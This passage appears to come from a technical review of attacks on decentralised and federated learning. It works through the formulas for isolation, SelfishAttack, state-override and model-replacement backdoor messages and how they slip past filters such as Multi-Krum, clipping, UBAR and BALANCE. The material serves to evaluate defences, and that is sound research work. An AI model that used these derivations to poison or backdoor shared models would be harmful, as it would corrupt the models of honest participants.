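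To cancel exactly, the attacker must know every model the victim is about to average. A cruder version needs only the models that the attacker itself receives. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, the published version of the paper that introduced the state-override attack, call it the echo attack. The attacker estimates what the victim learned from its own data by subtracting other neighbours' models from the victim's, and sends the estimate back. With equal weights, the estimate is

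$$x_v+\sum_{u}(x_v-x_u),$$

where $u$ runs over the attacker's other neighbours. If these are also the victim's honest neighbours, the result is the sandtrap message. Otherwise it is the sandtrap message with substitutes, which should work fairly well when honest models resemble one another.

Pasquini and colleagues wanted the victim's model to memorise its training data, because a model that does this leaks more about the data. They tested the attack on a torus of 36 users with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On average, the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data was about ten times as large for the victim as for the other users. The echo attacker, by contrast, sends the same estimate to all its neighbours, so it spreads the victim's contribution through the network instead of removing it.

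### What everyone else receives

The message to the victim achieves only half of the exclusion. It ensures that the victim learns nothing from the others, at least under plain averaging. To keep the victim's contribution from the others, Raynal and colleagues give the attacker another message. They describe it as the average of the honest models without the victim's, but the formula they print for a recipient $i$ is

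$$m_i=\sum_{j\ \text{honest},\ j\ne v}W_{ij}\,x_j .$$

The weights here sum to less than one because they leave out the attacker's share, and also the victim's if $i$ is a neighbour of the victim. The resulting model is therefore closer to zero than the average would be. Dividing it by the sum of the weights would correct this.

For example, suppose a participant and its honest neighbour are both at 10, the victim is at 4, and these three and the attacker each have weight 1/4. The average without the victim is 10, but the formula gives (10 + 10)/4 = 5. If the attacker sends 5, the participant moves to 7.25. If it sends the true average of 10, the participant moves to 8.5.

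Neither message removes the victim's influence, which would require the participant to stay at 10. The attacker could achieve that by sending 16, since the average of 10, 10, 4 and 16 is 10. In general, it would send

$$m_i=x_i+\frac{W_{iv}}{W_{ib}}\,(x_i-x_v),$$

which has the same effect as if both the attacker and the victim had sent $i$ a copy of its own model. Raynal and colleagues do not use such a message. Their attack cuts the victim off from the others but only weakens its influence on them.

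Even the corrected message would work only on participants with a link to the attacker. In the nine-participant torus, two of the victim's three honest neighbours have no such link, and they keep including the victim's models in their averages whatever the attacker does. In the dumbbell, the same is true of three of the victim's four honest neighbours.

Isolation can even increase the victim's influence, because its neighbours still move towards it while it no longer moves towards them. Suppose that three users communicate only with one another and the victim. They start at 12, the victim stays at 0, and nobody trains. If each of the three gives a weight of 1/4 to every model in this group of four, they move to 9, then 6.75, then about 5.1, and approach 0. The honest victim then has the same effect as the attacker in the fixed-value attack. Local training limits this effect, but the victim's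 data can still influence the others' models more than they would if the victim were not isolated.

### Results under self-centred clipping

Raynal and colleagues used the same set-up as in their state-override test and chose one of the attacker's neighbours as the victim. After 300 epochs, the accuracies were:

| Network | Clipping radius | All honest users, no attack | Victim | Other honest users |
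|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torus | Ideal | 83.9% | 15.4% | 62.1% |
| Torus | Constant | 87.0% | 9.2% | 49.4% |
| Dumbbell | Ideal | 62.6% | 23.5% | 43.3% |
| Dumbbell | Constant | 80.8% | 9.0% | 35.3% |

The victim did far worse than the other users in every case, but the others also lost between 19 and 46 percentage points. That is a large drop for an attack meant to exclude the victim without otherwise disturbing the others' training.

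The derivation of the cancelling message applies only to plain averaging. Under clipping, the attacker may be unable to cancel all of the honest neighbours' influence. Suppose the victim on the torus has three honest neighbours, all at the same distance from it and in the same direction. To cancel their combined influence, the attacker needs a message three times as far from the victim in the opposite direction.

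- With a constant radius of 1, such a message gets through in full only if the neighbours are within 1/3 of the victim. If they are at a distance of 1 or more, the victim clips all four differences to the same length, and the attacker cancels only one of the three honest pulls.
- The ideal radius is √3 times the neighbours' distance, so the attacker can cancel at most √3/3, or 58%, of their pull. If the honest differences are at right angles to one another, however, the cancelling message fits within the radius and works completely.

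The victim's accuracy also suggests that isolation was incomplete under the ideal radius. A fully isolated user trains as if it were alone, so if the victim had the same data each time, its accuracy should have been about the same in all four runs, regardless of the network or radius. It was 9.2% and 9.0% with the constant radius, but 15.4% and 23.5% with the ideal radius.

A model that recognised only two digits could not reach the last figure, 23.5%, because the two most common digits in the MNIST test set, 1 and 2, make up only 21.7% of its images. The victim must therefore have learned something from its neighbours, unless its own data covered at least three digits.

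The ideal radius thus seems to have protected the victim better than the constant one, although it had let the state-override attack finish sooner. A radius that grows with disagreement helps a sandtrapped user because it gives honest neighbours more influence on that user's model.

A very small radius would not help, because the filter itself would then isolate the user. Pasquini and colleagues note that as the radius approaches zero, self-centred clipping turns into separate training for everyone.

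### When the victim is the bridge

In the dumbbell, the attacker has two neighbours, and choosing either as its victim also cuts the bridge between the groups. Raynal and colleagues chose a user whose group had three other members. With the ideal radius, these three averaged 35.8% and the four users across the bridge averaged 48.8%. With the constant radius, the figures were 24.7% and 45.2%.

The victim does not incorporate what it receives from the far group, so it can no longer pass it on. Each group is left with roughly what its own members have learned. If each of the eight honest users held an equal share of the ten digits, the victim's three group-mates would have just under four digits between them, and the far group would have five. Recognising those digits perfectly would give accuracies of about 37% and 50%, close to the results with the ideal radius.

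The victim's group-mates also receive its one-sided model in every round, and the attacker has no link through which to counteract it. Raynal and colleagues attribute part of this group's lower accuracy to the victim's poor contributions. The stubborn-victim effect explains why such contributions could do so much damage. It also explains why the damage was greater with the constant radius, under which the victim appears to have been more isolated.

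The network meets the standard assumption about attackers because the honest subgraph is connected when it includes the victim. But the assumption does not cover what happens once the attacker stops the victim from relaying information, when the remaining honest users form two groups with no reliable connection.

### Isolation or sabotage?

An accuracy near 10% may be the normal result of training alone on these data. A user with images of only one digit will train a model that always predicts that digit, which gives an accuracy between 8.9% and 11.4% on the full test set, depending on the digit. The victim's 9.0% and 9.2% are in this range, as is the all-zero model's 9.8%. Accuracy therefore cannot be used to tell whether the attacker isolated the victim or just destroyed its model.

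A more direct test would be to train the victim alone, from the same starting parameters and on the same sequence of images, and compare the resulting model with the one it learned under attack. If the isolation were perfect, the two models would be identical, so any distance between them would measure how far the attack fell short. Accuracy on each digit would also help, because an isolated user should do well on its own digits, while a user with a ruined model would probably fail even on those.

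The other users' losses are just as hard to interpret. If they learned nothing from the victim, they could not recognise any digit that only the victim had. With an equal share of the digits per user, they would lose about 12 points. Even if the victim held the two most common digits, they would lose only 21.7 points. On the torus with the constant radius, they lost 37.6 points, so exclusion alone is unlikely to explain the result.

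The shrunken message is a possible cause of the larger losses, with the constant radius, among users the attacker meant to leave alone. Suppose the honest users have all reached the same model, at a distance of 9 from zero, and give each model a weight of 1/5. For an attacker's neighbour with no link to the victim, the printed formula gives a message equal to 4/5 of that model, which is 1.8 closer to zero. A constant radius of 1 shortens this difference to 1, so the user moves 0.2 towards zero, as far as a state-override message could move it in one round. The ideal radius would be zero because the honest users agree, and the message would have no effect. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the attacker was partly sabotaging users it meant to leave alone.

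The fair comparison for these users is a run with no attacker and no victim. Raynal and colleagues refer to this baseline when they call these users relatively unharmed, but they don't report its accuracy. In the dumbbell, the two groups would be disconnected in this baseline because the victim is the bridge between them.

Two further runs would show which message causes the damage. In one, the attacker would send the cancelling message to the victim and behave honestly towards everyone else. In the other, it would send the printed message to everyone else and not attack the victim directly.

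Repeating the test with IID data would separate isolation from sabotage most clearly. A user with an eighth of the MNIST images, spread evenly over all ten digits, should reach well over 90% accuracy without help. If the victim's accuracy still fell to 9%, the attacker must have ruined its model. If it stayed above 90%, the victim could be completely isolated with little harm to its model.

### SelfishAttack

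Jia, Fang and Gong (2023), in *Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning*, ran some of these missing controls for a related attack. In their SelfishAttack, a group of participants tries to end up with better models than everyone else. Their example is a group of banks that train a fraud detector together, some of which want the best detector for themselves. The selfish participants exchange honest models among themselves and send manipulated ones to the others.

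They cannot simply ruin the others' models, because they also want to learn from them. For each participant $i$ outside the group, they choose the model $\hat w_i$ that it should have after aggregation by minimising

$$\|\hat w_i-w_i\|^2-\lambda\,\|\hat w_i-\tilde w_i\|^2 .$$

Here $w_i$ is the model that $i$ has just trained, and $\tilde w_i$ is the model it would get by aggregating only the models from outside the selfish group. Minimising the first term keeps $i$'s model close to its own data, so that $i$ still has something useful to send. Subtracting the second term rewards distance from the model the honest participants would have produced together. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

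For $\lambda<1$, the best choice in each parameter is

$$\frac{w_i-\lambda\tilde w_i}{1-\lambda},$$

or the nearest value the selfish group can or wants to reach. At $\lambda=0$, this is the participant's own model, as in the sandtrap attack. At $\lambda=1/2$, it is $2w_i-\tilde w_i$, as far beyond the participant's own model as that model is from the joint one. At $\lambda=1$ or above, the best choice is always at one end of the permitted range.

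Jia and colleagues work out the messages that achieve this under three aggregation rules. Suppose five honest participants are at 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9, and two selfish ones want the participant at 6 to keep its own value:

| Rule | Selfish messages | What the participant computes |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 6 and 13 | 42/7 = 6 |
| Median (the middle value) | 6 and 6 | the middle of 1, 2, 5, 6, 6, 6, 9 is 6 |
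| Trimmed mean (drops the two highest and two lowest) | 7 and 100 | the mean of 5, 6 and 7 is 6 |

Under averaging, one selfish participant sends the target and the other sends the cancelling value. Under the median, both can usually send the target. If the total number of participants is even, however, the median is the mean of the two middle values, and the group sometimes has to adjust its messages. Under the trimmed mean, the 100 is a decoy. The filter discards the two highest values, which are now the 100 and the honest 9, so it keeps the 7.

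The filters limit the attack. In this example, the selfish pair can move the median no higher than 6 and the trimmed mean no higher than about 6.7, so the participant at 9 has to take in something from the others. Plain averaging sets no limit, but Jia and colleagues keep the result within the range of the honest values to avoid detection.

They prove that the attack's messages are optimal for the objective in each round and conclude that the median and trimmed mean cannot defend against the attack. The proof does not support so strong a conclusion, because it shows only that the selfish group can do the best that a filter allows. Only the experiments address how much the filter allows and how much accuracy the others lose over a whole training run.

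Their main test had 20 participants, six of them selfish, in a complete network, where the selfish group receives every model it needs for the attack. The data were CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The classes were spread unevenly, but most participants had examples of all of them. Jia and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0 for averaging, 0.5 for the median and 1 for the trimmed mean. The mean accuracies were:

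| Set-up | Selfish group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, averaging | 62.7% | 62.7% |
| Everyone trains alone | 32.1% | 30.7% |
| The two groups train separately | 50.5% | 57.8% |
| SelfishAttack on averaging | 47.5% | 32.6% |
| SelfishAttack on the median | 54.3% | 42.5% |
| SelfishAttack on the trimmed mean | 59.7% | 48.4% |
| Random noise on averaging | 9.8% | 8.9% |

The attack on averaging, with $\lambda=0$, is in effect a sandtrap for all 14 honest participants at once. They ended at 32.6%, just above the 30.7% they reached by training alone, as expected from isolation. Random noise sabotaged them instead, taking them down to 8.9%. On two other datasets, isolated participants also scored slightly higher than they did by training alone, with 57.5% against 54.5% on handwritten characters and 64.7% against 63.7% on judging the mood of tweets.

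The victims may have stayed slightly ahead because the attack starts late. The selfish group waits until its training losses have almost stopped falling, when the others have little left to teach it. By then everyone should have a reasonably good joint model, so the victims probably lost most of what they had gained from collaborating, and isolation can do harm even if it begins well into training.

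When the selfish group isolated everyone else under averaging, it reached 47.5%, less than the 50.5% it would have achieved by leaving and training separately, because participants who learn only from their own data soon have less to offer. With the median and the trimmed mean, the honest participants kept more of their joint knowledge, and the selfish group did better than it would have alone. The honest participants would have done better without the selfish group in all three cases, since they reached 57.8% by themselves.

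SelfishAttack had a modest advantage over a cruder strategy, in which the selfish group damages the others with an older poisoning attack and then ignores their models. When the others used the trimmed mean, the cruder strategy put the group 10.0 points ahead of them, compared with 11.3 for SelfishAttack. SelfishAttack mainly improved the group's own accuracy, which was 59.7% instead of 54.0%.

Four more elaborate filters also did not eliminate the gap. It ranged from 6.9 points with FLTrust, which gives less weight to models that differ from the participant's own, to 18.9 points with Krum, which adopts the single model closest to the others.

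These results provide little information about sparse networks. Gabrielli and Tolomei observe that the tests mainly used complete networks, where every position is equivalent. Jia and colleagues also tried a partially connected network, but they did not choose the selfish participants by position.

Jia and colleagues suggest using cryptography to force each participant to send the same model to everyone. They expect this to weaken SelfishAttack but not to stop it, because the attackers could still agree on one harmful model to send to all. The rule would be more effective against the sandtrap attack in a complete network with plain, equally weighted averaging, because the attacker could not single out a victim. In a sparse network, the rule would not affect an attacker whose only link is to the victim, because that attacker sends just one message anyway.

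## The state-override attack against other filters and on medical data

The 2023 experiments tested the state-override attack against only one filter, self-centred clipping. A year later, Raynal and Troncoso tested it against two more and argued that the problem lies in filtering itself, because whatever lets a user learn from others also lets an attacker manipulate that user. In the version published in 2025, they conclude that the common filters are unsuitable for medicine and self-driving cars, where errors can injure people.

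Their experiments support this less firmly than the conclusion suggests, because some runs ended before the attackers had taken over and others were not compared with a run without attackers. Their theorems rule out perfect detection of harmful models, but a filter that misses some can still be useful.

### Distance filters and behaviour filters

Raynal and Troncoso sort filters by what they measure. A distance filter scores a received model $x$ by its distance $\|x-r\|$ from a reference $r$. A behaviour filter scores it by $E(x)-E(r)$, where $E$ is the error rate, or another measure of poor performance, on some test data. With either filter, the user accepts models that score below a threshold. Self-centred clipping is a distance filter whose reference is the user's own model, but it clips distant models instead of rejecting them.

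Multi-Krum is a distance-based filter that a server uses in federated learning. With $n$ participants, of whom up to $f$ are assumed to be attackers, it adds up each model's distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest models and averages the $n-f$ models with the lowest totals.

RoFL, also designed for a server, limits the length of each participant's update, measured from a fixed reference of zero. Participants encrypt their updates, so each participant attaches a cryptographic proof that its update is within the limit.

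Error-rate rejection filters updates by their effect on a model's behaviour. For each update, the user builds one model with it and one without it, then compares their error rates on test data. The user rejects the $f$ updates that raise the error most. RD-SVM, a simpler behaviour filter, rejects any model with a higher loss than the user's current one.

### Two attackers among twenty users

Raynal and Troncoso attacked Multi-Krum, RoFL with a limit of 1, and self-centred clipping with a radius of 1. Eighteen honest users and two attackers trained a small neural network on MNIST for 50 epochs. Multi-Krum and RoFL ran on a server, while self-centred clipping ran among users who were all connected to one another. The target was again the all-zero model.

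With data split by class, the honest users' accuracy did not rise under any of the filters. Their models moved towards the target, and with Multi-Krum the distance approached zero. With IID data, the honest users learned, but their models still drifted towards the target. The models had not reached it by epoch 50, and Raynal and Troncoso infer from the trend that the attack would eventually have succeeded. It might have, but the distance could also have levelled off once training offset the attackers' pull.

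With IID data, the distance curves for clipping and RoFL overlapped, probably because both rules impose the same limit. Two of 20 equally weighted participants, each limited to a length of 1, can move the average by at most 2/20 = 0.1 per epoch, or by 5 over the whole run.

The attackers may have needed little knowledge to do this. Against clipping, they sent each user the negated sum of the clipped differences between the other users' models and that user's own. If the honest models agree, these differences are all zero, so the attackers send the all-zero model. The attack is then the same as the fixed-value attack, which requires no information about anyone else's model.

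The Multi-Krum result is puzzling. Suppose models have one parameter and all 18 honest ones are at 1. To bring the average of 20 models to zero, the two attackers must send models that sum to −18, say −9 each. Multi-Krum kept about 11 models in these tests, so it counted about nine neighbours for each score. Every honest model would score 0 and each attacker about 80, so the server would drop both attackers. Splitting the data by class spreads the honest models out and makes the attackers stand out somewhat less, but the honest models would have to differ by many times their average length before Multi-Krum accepted such messages. Raynal and Troncoso do not explain why it did.

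The distance to zero might also have fallen without an attack, because averaging models that point in different directions produces a model closer to zero. Raynal and Troncoso report distances only under attack, so there are no attack-free distances to compare with. In more recent server-based tests, *LiBRA* (2026) found that Krum and Multi-Krum admitted no attackers in the last ten rounds of training. Those attackers tried to plant backdoors or teach false labels and did not send state-override messages.

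### A smaller threshold slows everyone down

Raynal and Troncoso also varied the clipping radius, again for 50 epochs. The table's last column gives the farthest two attackers among 20 equally weighted users could move the honest average in that time.

| Radius | Without an attack | Under attack | Farthest possible move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Accuracy does not rise | Distance to target falls very slowly | 2.5 |
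| 1 | Accuracy rises but stays below its best | Distance falls, but no takeover | 5 |
| 5 | Users learn quickly | Distance is close to zero just before epoch 50 | 25 |

They conclude that the radius sets the speed of both learning and manipulation, so no value allows learning while preventing manipulation. Attackers can also exploit an adaptive radius by enlarging it.

But 50 epochs is a short run. In the 2023 tests, users on the torus with a radius of 1 reached 87% accuracy after 300 epochs without an attack. The radius also limits each sender separately. If a user has 17 honest neighbours and two attackers, the honest neighbours can move it by up to 17/20 of the radius per epoch, and the attackers by only 2/20. However, the attackers can pull in the same direction throughout training, while the honest neighbours' pulls partly cancel.

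### Diabetes and steering

To test the attack on medical data, Raynal and Troncoso reproduced a published set-up for predicting diabetes. Ten users, two of them attackers, held between 39 and 80 patient records each. With all three filters, every honest user's model ended up predicting "no diabetes" for every patient, so the share of diabetic patients detected, a standard measure in medicine, was zero. The honest users' error rate settled at 32% because about that share of the test patients had the disease. This matched the best result in the original work, so the error rate alone would have suggested that the filters had worked.

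It is less certain that the attackers caused this. If the best model in the original work was also wrong 32% of the time, training on these data may achieve little more than always answering "no". The learning rate was only 0.00001, and a barely trained model might give everyone the same answer without any attack. Raynal and Troncoso compare their result with the figure in the original work, not with an attack-free run of their own.

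The second application, predicting a car's steering angle from a photograph of the road, has the same gap. One of the 11 vehicles was the attacker. The root-mean-square error stalled at about 0.25, compared with 0.107 in the original work. With Multi-Krum and RoFL, the shared model always predicted an angle of zero. With clipping, the users' models predicted only positive angles that were much too small. However, Raynal and Troncoso trained for 300 epochs instead of the original 3,000, so shorter training may explain some of the difference.

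### Why room to learn is room to be manipulated

Raynal and Troncoso's argument about distance filters has four steps:

1. A distance filter accepts every model within a certain distance of its reference. It makes no mistakes only if all the models inside this boundary are harmless and all those outside are harmful.
2. A user who could draw such a boundary would have to know which models are good for the task. It could then search inside the boundary for a good model and would not need anyone else's.
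3. A user with something left to learn therefore cannot draw the boundary perfectly. Some harmful models lie inside it, and an attacker can send one in every round.
4. If the attacker can move the user by $\tau$ per round and the target is at a distance $D$, the takeover needs about $D/\tau$ rounds. A smaller threshold delays it but also slows learning.

The theorem covers the part about perfect detection, and the 2024 version only sketches its proof. The sketch assumes that a user who can recognise a good model can also find one, given unlimited time to search. Raynal and Troncoso acknowledge that this search is inefficient. It is infeasible for a network with thousands of parameters, so a user might be able to recognise a good model and still need other people's help to train one.

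The estimate of $D/\tau$ rounds ignores everything that pulls the user's model back, including its own training and its honest neighbours. These can matter, since He and colleagues proved that clipping with the ideal radius keeps the total drift finite when the attackers' weight is small enough.

A user can benefit from others without knowing which of them are honest. Suppose 11 participants estimate the same number. Ten are honest and one is an attacker. The honest estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a typical size of 1, so their average would have a typical error of about 0.32. If everyone takes the median of all 11 values, the attacker can only move the result between the fifth- and sixth-smallest honest estimates. Even an attacker that has seen all the estimates can raise the typical error only to about 0.5, which is half the error each honest participant would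 have alone.

This is closer to what filter designers usually promise. *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (2022) defines the goal as bringing every honest participant close to the best model for the honest participants' data. The theorem doesn't rule out meeting that goal, but it does rule out a filter that removes all risk. In a medical application, even a small permitted change could matter if an attacker used it to plant a backdoor.

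Filters can also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. In *On the Tension Between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, Yang et al. (2025) showed a tension between robustness and accuracy by proving limits on how fast training can converge with a robust aggregation rule and no attackers. In *LiBRA*'s tests, the rules that select some models and discard others had median accuracies from 71.4% to 81.6%, compared with 82.2% for plain averaging.

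### Testing a model on one's own data

The argument about behaviour filters is that they depend on the user's test data. If these data represent the whole task well, the user can judge other people's models accurately but could also train a good model alone. Otherwise, the user has much to gain from other people's models but cannot judge them.

Raynal and Troncoso tested this with ten honest users and no attacker. Nine had between 5% and 15% of the MNIST training images each, and the tenth judged their updates. An update counted as harmful if it scored badly on the whole of MNIST. When the tenth user had a tenth of the images, spread evenly over the digits, it accepted 31.5% of the harmful updates with RD-SVM and 36.9% with error-rate rejection. When it had images of only two digits, about half of the updates it accepted were harmful. As it received more data, it judged updates better but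 had less to gain from the other users.

These error rates are less serious than they sound, because an honest update that made the model very slightly worse also counted as harmful, and accepting one does little harm. A user with 6,000 images of all ten digits could easily recognise the all-zero model, which gets about 90% of them wrong.

The proof sketch also requires more test data than a filter needs, because the data must give an accurate error rate for every model the user could train. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, 738 random test examples are enough to estimate one received model's error rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever the model's size. Judging 1,000 models with the same overall confidence takes about 2,100 examples, provided that the senders cannot tailor their models to those examples. Training a good model may require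 many more, so a user can have enough data to test received models but too little to train a good one alone.

Raynal and Troncoso's argument is much stronger when a user's data do not cover the whole task. A user who has only seen the digits 0 to 4 cannot test whether a model reads an 8 correctly. This user has the most to learn about the digits 5 to 9, and an attacker can teach it anything about them. Testing a model on ordinary images also does not reveal a backdoor.

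### Combining distance and behaviour: UBAR

Raynal and Troncoso did not test filters that measure both distance and behaviour, but they expect such filters to face the same trade-off. UBAR, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2020, is one such filter. A participant first selects the neighbours whose models are closest to its own, then averages only the selected models that have a lower loss than its own. *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, credits this combination with checking both a model's geometry and its usefulness.

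UBAR's second stage should stop an abrupt switch to the all-zero model once the participant has learned something, because that model's loss is higher. A working model with a backdoor could have a low loss and pass. To use UBAR, a participant must also know what share of its neighbours are malicious.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, compared UBAR with other filters on MNIST, using the error rate of the worst-affected honest participant. With UBAR, this rate was 14% or 15% under most attacks but 90% when the attackers trained on random noise, although a model trained that way should fail the loss test. Even without an attack, the rate rose to 42% when each participant had data for only three digits. Models from neighbours with other digits do badly on the participant's own data, so a filter that tests them on that data discards the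 models from which the participant could learn most.

### BALANCE and its shrinking threshold

Fang and colleagues' own filter, BALANCE, is a distance filter whose threshold shrinks during training. Participant $i$ accepts a neighbour's model only if

$$\|x_i-x_j\|\le \gamma\,e^{-\kappa t/T}\,\|x_i\|,$$

where $t$ is the current round and $T$ the total number of rounds. It averages the accepted models and combines the result with its own, giving its own a weight $\alpha$. The default settings are $\gamma=0.3$, $\kappa=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, so the threshold falls from 30% of the model's length to about 11%.

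In the main MNIST test, 20 participants, four of them attackers, had ten neighbours each and trained for 2,000 rounds. The worst-affected honest participant had an error rate of 10% without an attack and at most 11% under seven different attacks, including one adapted to BALANCE. Participants who trained alone had error rates of up to 29%. Honest participants therefore learned a great deal from one another despite the attackers. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that filters must sacrifice either learning or robustness. With self-centred clipping, three of the attacks produced error rates of 91%.

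None of the attacks pulled the participants steadily towards a chosen model, however, and the threshold leaves ample room for that. Suppose all honest participants hold the same model $x$, two of each participant's ten neighbours are attackers, and nobody trains. The attackers want to reach zero, so they send a copy of $x$ that is shorter by exactly the permitted amount. Everyone accepts it, and the new model is

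$$x^{t+1}=\Big(1-0.5\times\tfrac{2}{10}\times0.3\,e^{-t/T}\Big)x^t=\big(1-0.03\,e^{-t/T}\big)\,x^t .$$

The model loses 3% of its length in the first round. After about 157 of the 2,000 rounds, only 1% is left.

For other targets, the useful figure is the total distance the attackers could cover. If the model's length stays about the same, this is

$$0.03\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}e^{-t/T}\approx0.03\times2000\times0.63\approx38$$

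times that length. Without the shrinking it would be 60 times, so the shrinking removes only about a third of the attackers' reach. A target at a distance of one or two model lengths is well within range either way.

Training would counteract the drift, but perhaps not enough. For a model of length 10, the attackers' first push is 0.3. At the MNIST test's learning rate of 0.0003, a single training step would need a gradient of length 1,000 to undo that push, though many steps per round could undo more. Only an experiment could show whether the drift survives real training with differing data. When Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated a BALANCE test, well-placed attackers in a random network planted a backdoor almost every time, which suggests that harmful models can pass the filter.

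A threshold that shrinks faster could limit how far the attackers can move a model in total, but it would have the drawback Raynal and Troncoso describe. To keep the total to about a tenth of the model's length over 2,000 rounds, $\kappa$ would have to be about 600. After 20 rounds, a participant would accept only models that differed from its own model by less than 0.1% of that model's length, and it would soon be training alone. Fang and colleagues found that participants reject honest models when $\kappa$ is too large.

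Their theorem does not settle the matter. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least at a rate $\mu$ in every direction, it allows the attackers to leave an honest participant with an excess loss of up to

$$\frac{2\gamma\rho\psi(1-\alpha)}{\mu\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\psi$ a limit on the model's length and $\rho$ a limit on the gradient's. The theorem's assumptions already imply that the excess loss can't exceed $\rho^2/2\mu$, whatever the filter does. The guarantee therefore adds something only if $\rho/\psi$ is greater than $4\gamma(1-\alpha)/\eta$. In Fang and colleagues' test on linear regression, a problem that has the required kind of loss, this threshold is 1,000. The gradient there is twice the distance between the model and the correct answer, so a realistic ratio is at most about 4.

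The proof also replaces the shrinking threshold with its starting value, so the theorem does not show any benefit from shrinking it. Fang and colleagues found only a small benefit in their experiments. When they kept the threshold constant, the worst error rate rose from 11% to 14% under the adapted attack and hardly changed under the others. In a separate test with a median filter, an attack during the first half of training raised the error rate to 55%, compared with 38% for an attack during the second half. A threshold that shrinks during training is therefore most permissive early on, when attacks do the most harm.

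### Chosen targets in newer tests

*RESIST* (2025), which proposes a method for resilient decentralised learning, includes an attack that resembles an attempt to impose the all-zero model. The attacker controls two or four randomly chosen links and replaces every message on them with zeros. Increasing the number of links from two to four changed the final accuracy by less than one percentage point. This is encouraging, but the attack only sends a fixed value on a few links, and it does not cancel honest messages or adjust the zeros to get past a filter.

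In other recent tests, the attackers aim for a chosen behaviour instead of an exact list of parameters. In *BackDFL*, Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026) tested 13 defences, including BALANCE, UBAR, self-centred clipping and Multi-Krum, against six kinds of backdoor attack. One attack, closely related to the state-override attack, scales up the malicious model so that it outweighs the others in the average. The attackers knew only what they could observe locally, not the shape of the network. Bouchiha and colleagues conclude that both the filters designed for decentralised learning and those adapted from server-based learning fail when as few as 15% of participants are malicious, especially if the participants' data differ.

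Their test is strict in two ways. They measure the backdoor's success on the worst-affected honest participant, so a defence must protect every honest participant to do well. They also give participants different starting models, which makes distance filters harder to use. Two unrelated random models of equal length are about 1.4 times that length apart, so with BALANCE's original limit of 0.3, a participant would at first reject every neighbour, including honest ones.

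Bouchiha and colleagues therefore include a version of BALANCE that sets its threshold from the distances a participant observes. The threshold is the median of these distances plus a measure of their spread, and it never rises from one round to the next. Attackers who make up a minority of a participant's neighbours can inflate the adaptive clipping radius by sending very distant models, but they could not inflate this threshold that way. They could still send models just within the threshold in every round.

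## The same attacker with and without a central server

Raynal and colleagues conclude from their attacks that decentralised learning is always less robust than federated learning, however the users are connected and whichever filter they use. They argue that without a server, a malicious participant has more influence on each neighbour, can attack one user's model separately, can send different messages to different users, and can see individual models. Supporters of decentralised learning, by contrast, often present it as more robust because it has no server that can fail.

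These arguments are much stronger for excluding a user than for imposing a model. Under plain averaging, an attacker can also impose a model through an honest server, and sometimes does so faster.

### Influence on one neighbour and on the whole group

If a server weights $n$ participants equally and limits the length of each contribution, every participant has $1/n$ of the influence on the joint model. Without a server, a participant's share of a neighbour's average depends on how many neighbours that neighbour has, so an attacker has more influence on each neighbour in a sparse network.

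Its influence on the whole group follows a different pattern. Suppose everyone has $d$ neighbours, gives each model a weight of $1/(d+1)$, and clips with a radius of 1. The attacker can move each neighbour by $1/(d+1)$ per round, and the average of the $n-1$ honest models by

$$\frac{d}{(d+1)(n-1)}.$$

For nine participants, this gives:

| Arrangement | Largest shift of one neighbour | Largest shift of the honest average |
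|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| Torus | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Complete network, or a server with the same limit | 0.111 | 0.111 |

With fewer links, the attacker has more influence over each neighbour but reaches fewer neighbours. This helps it isolate a victim but not impose its chosen model on the whole group.

An attacker with more links than everyone else is more dangerous. Suppose eight honest users form a ring and the attacker connects to all of them. The balanced rule bases a link's weight on the larger neighbour count of the two users it connects, so each of the attacker's links has a weight of 1/9. If the attacker claims to have only three neighbours, the weight rises to 1/4, and the attacker can move the honest average by 0.25 per round, more than twice as far as through a server.

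Raynal and colleagues tested how connectivity affects the dissensus attack on plain averaging. They kept the attacker's number of neighbours constant and connected the eight honest users first in a ring, then with four honest neighbours each, and finally in a complete network. The honest models were farthest from their common average in the ring and closest to it in the complete network.

More links helped, but probably not by reducing the attacker's weight. The dissensus formula already divides the message by that weight, so a neighbour's new model is

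$$x_i+(1-\varepsilon_i)\sum_{k\ \text{honest}}W_{ik}(x_k-x_i),$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the strength of the attack. The attacker's weight has disappeared. A likelier explanation is that the honest users mixed their models faster.

Disagreement is also an awkward measure for comparing decentralised learning with federated learning. Federated learning has only one joint model, so its disagreement is always zero, even if an attacker has made that model useless.

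### Imposing a model through an honest server

A participant in federated learning sees only the combined model that the server returns, so it cannot calculate an exact state-override message, which requires the honest participants' latest contributions. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that an attacker can impose a chosen model without knowing those contributions.

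In each round of their set-up, the server picks some of the $n$ participants and adds their changes to the joint model $G^t$:

$$G^{t+1}=G^t+\frac{s}{n}\sum_i\big(L_i-G^t\big),$$

where $L_i$ is participant $i$'s trained model and $s$ is the server's step size. To replace the joint model with a target $X$, the attacker submits

$$L=\frac{n}{s}\,(X-G^t)+G^t.$$

This is the state-override message without the term that cancels the honest changes. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) explains that the attacker can leave that term out because the honest changes roughly cancel one another as the joint model converges.

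Suppose the server averages ten models, the joint model is at 4, and the target is 10. The attacker sends 10 × 6 + 4 = 64. If the nine honest changes add up to 0.3, the new joint model is 10.03. To get this close, the attacker must know the factor $n/s$, which is ten here, but a rough estimate is enough to do damage. If the estimate is 20% too low, the joint model still moves about 80% of the way to the target.

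Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this attack, called model replacement, to install working models with backdoors. One attacker selected in a single round could achieve 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, model replacement needed eight attackers to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, while poisoning training data alone needed 400.

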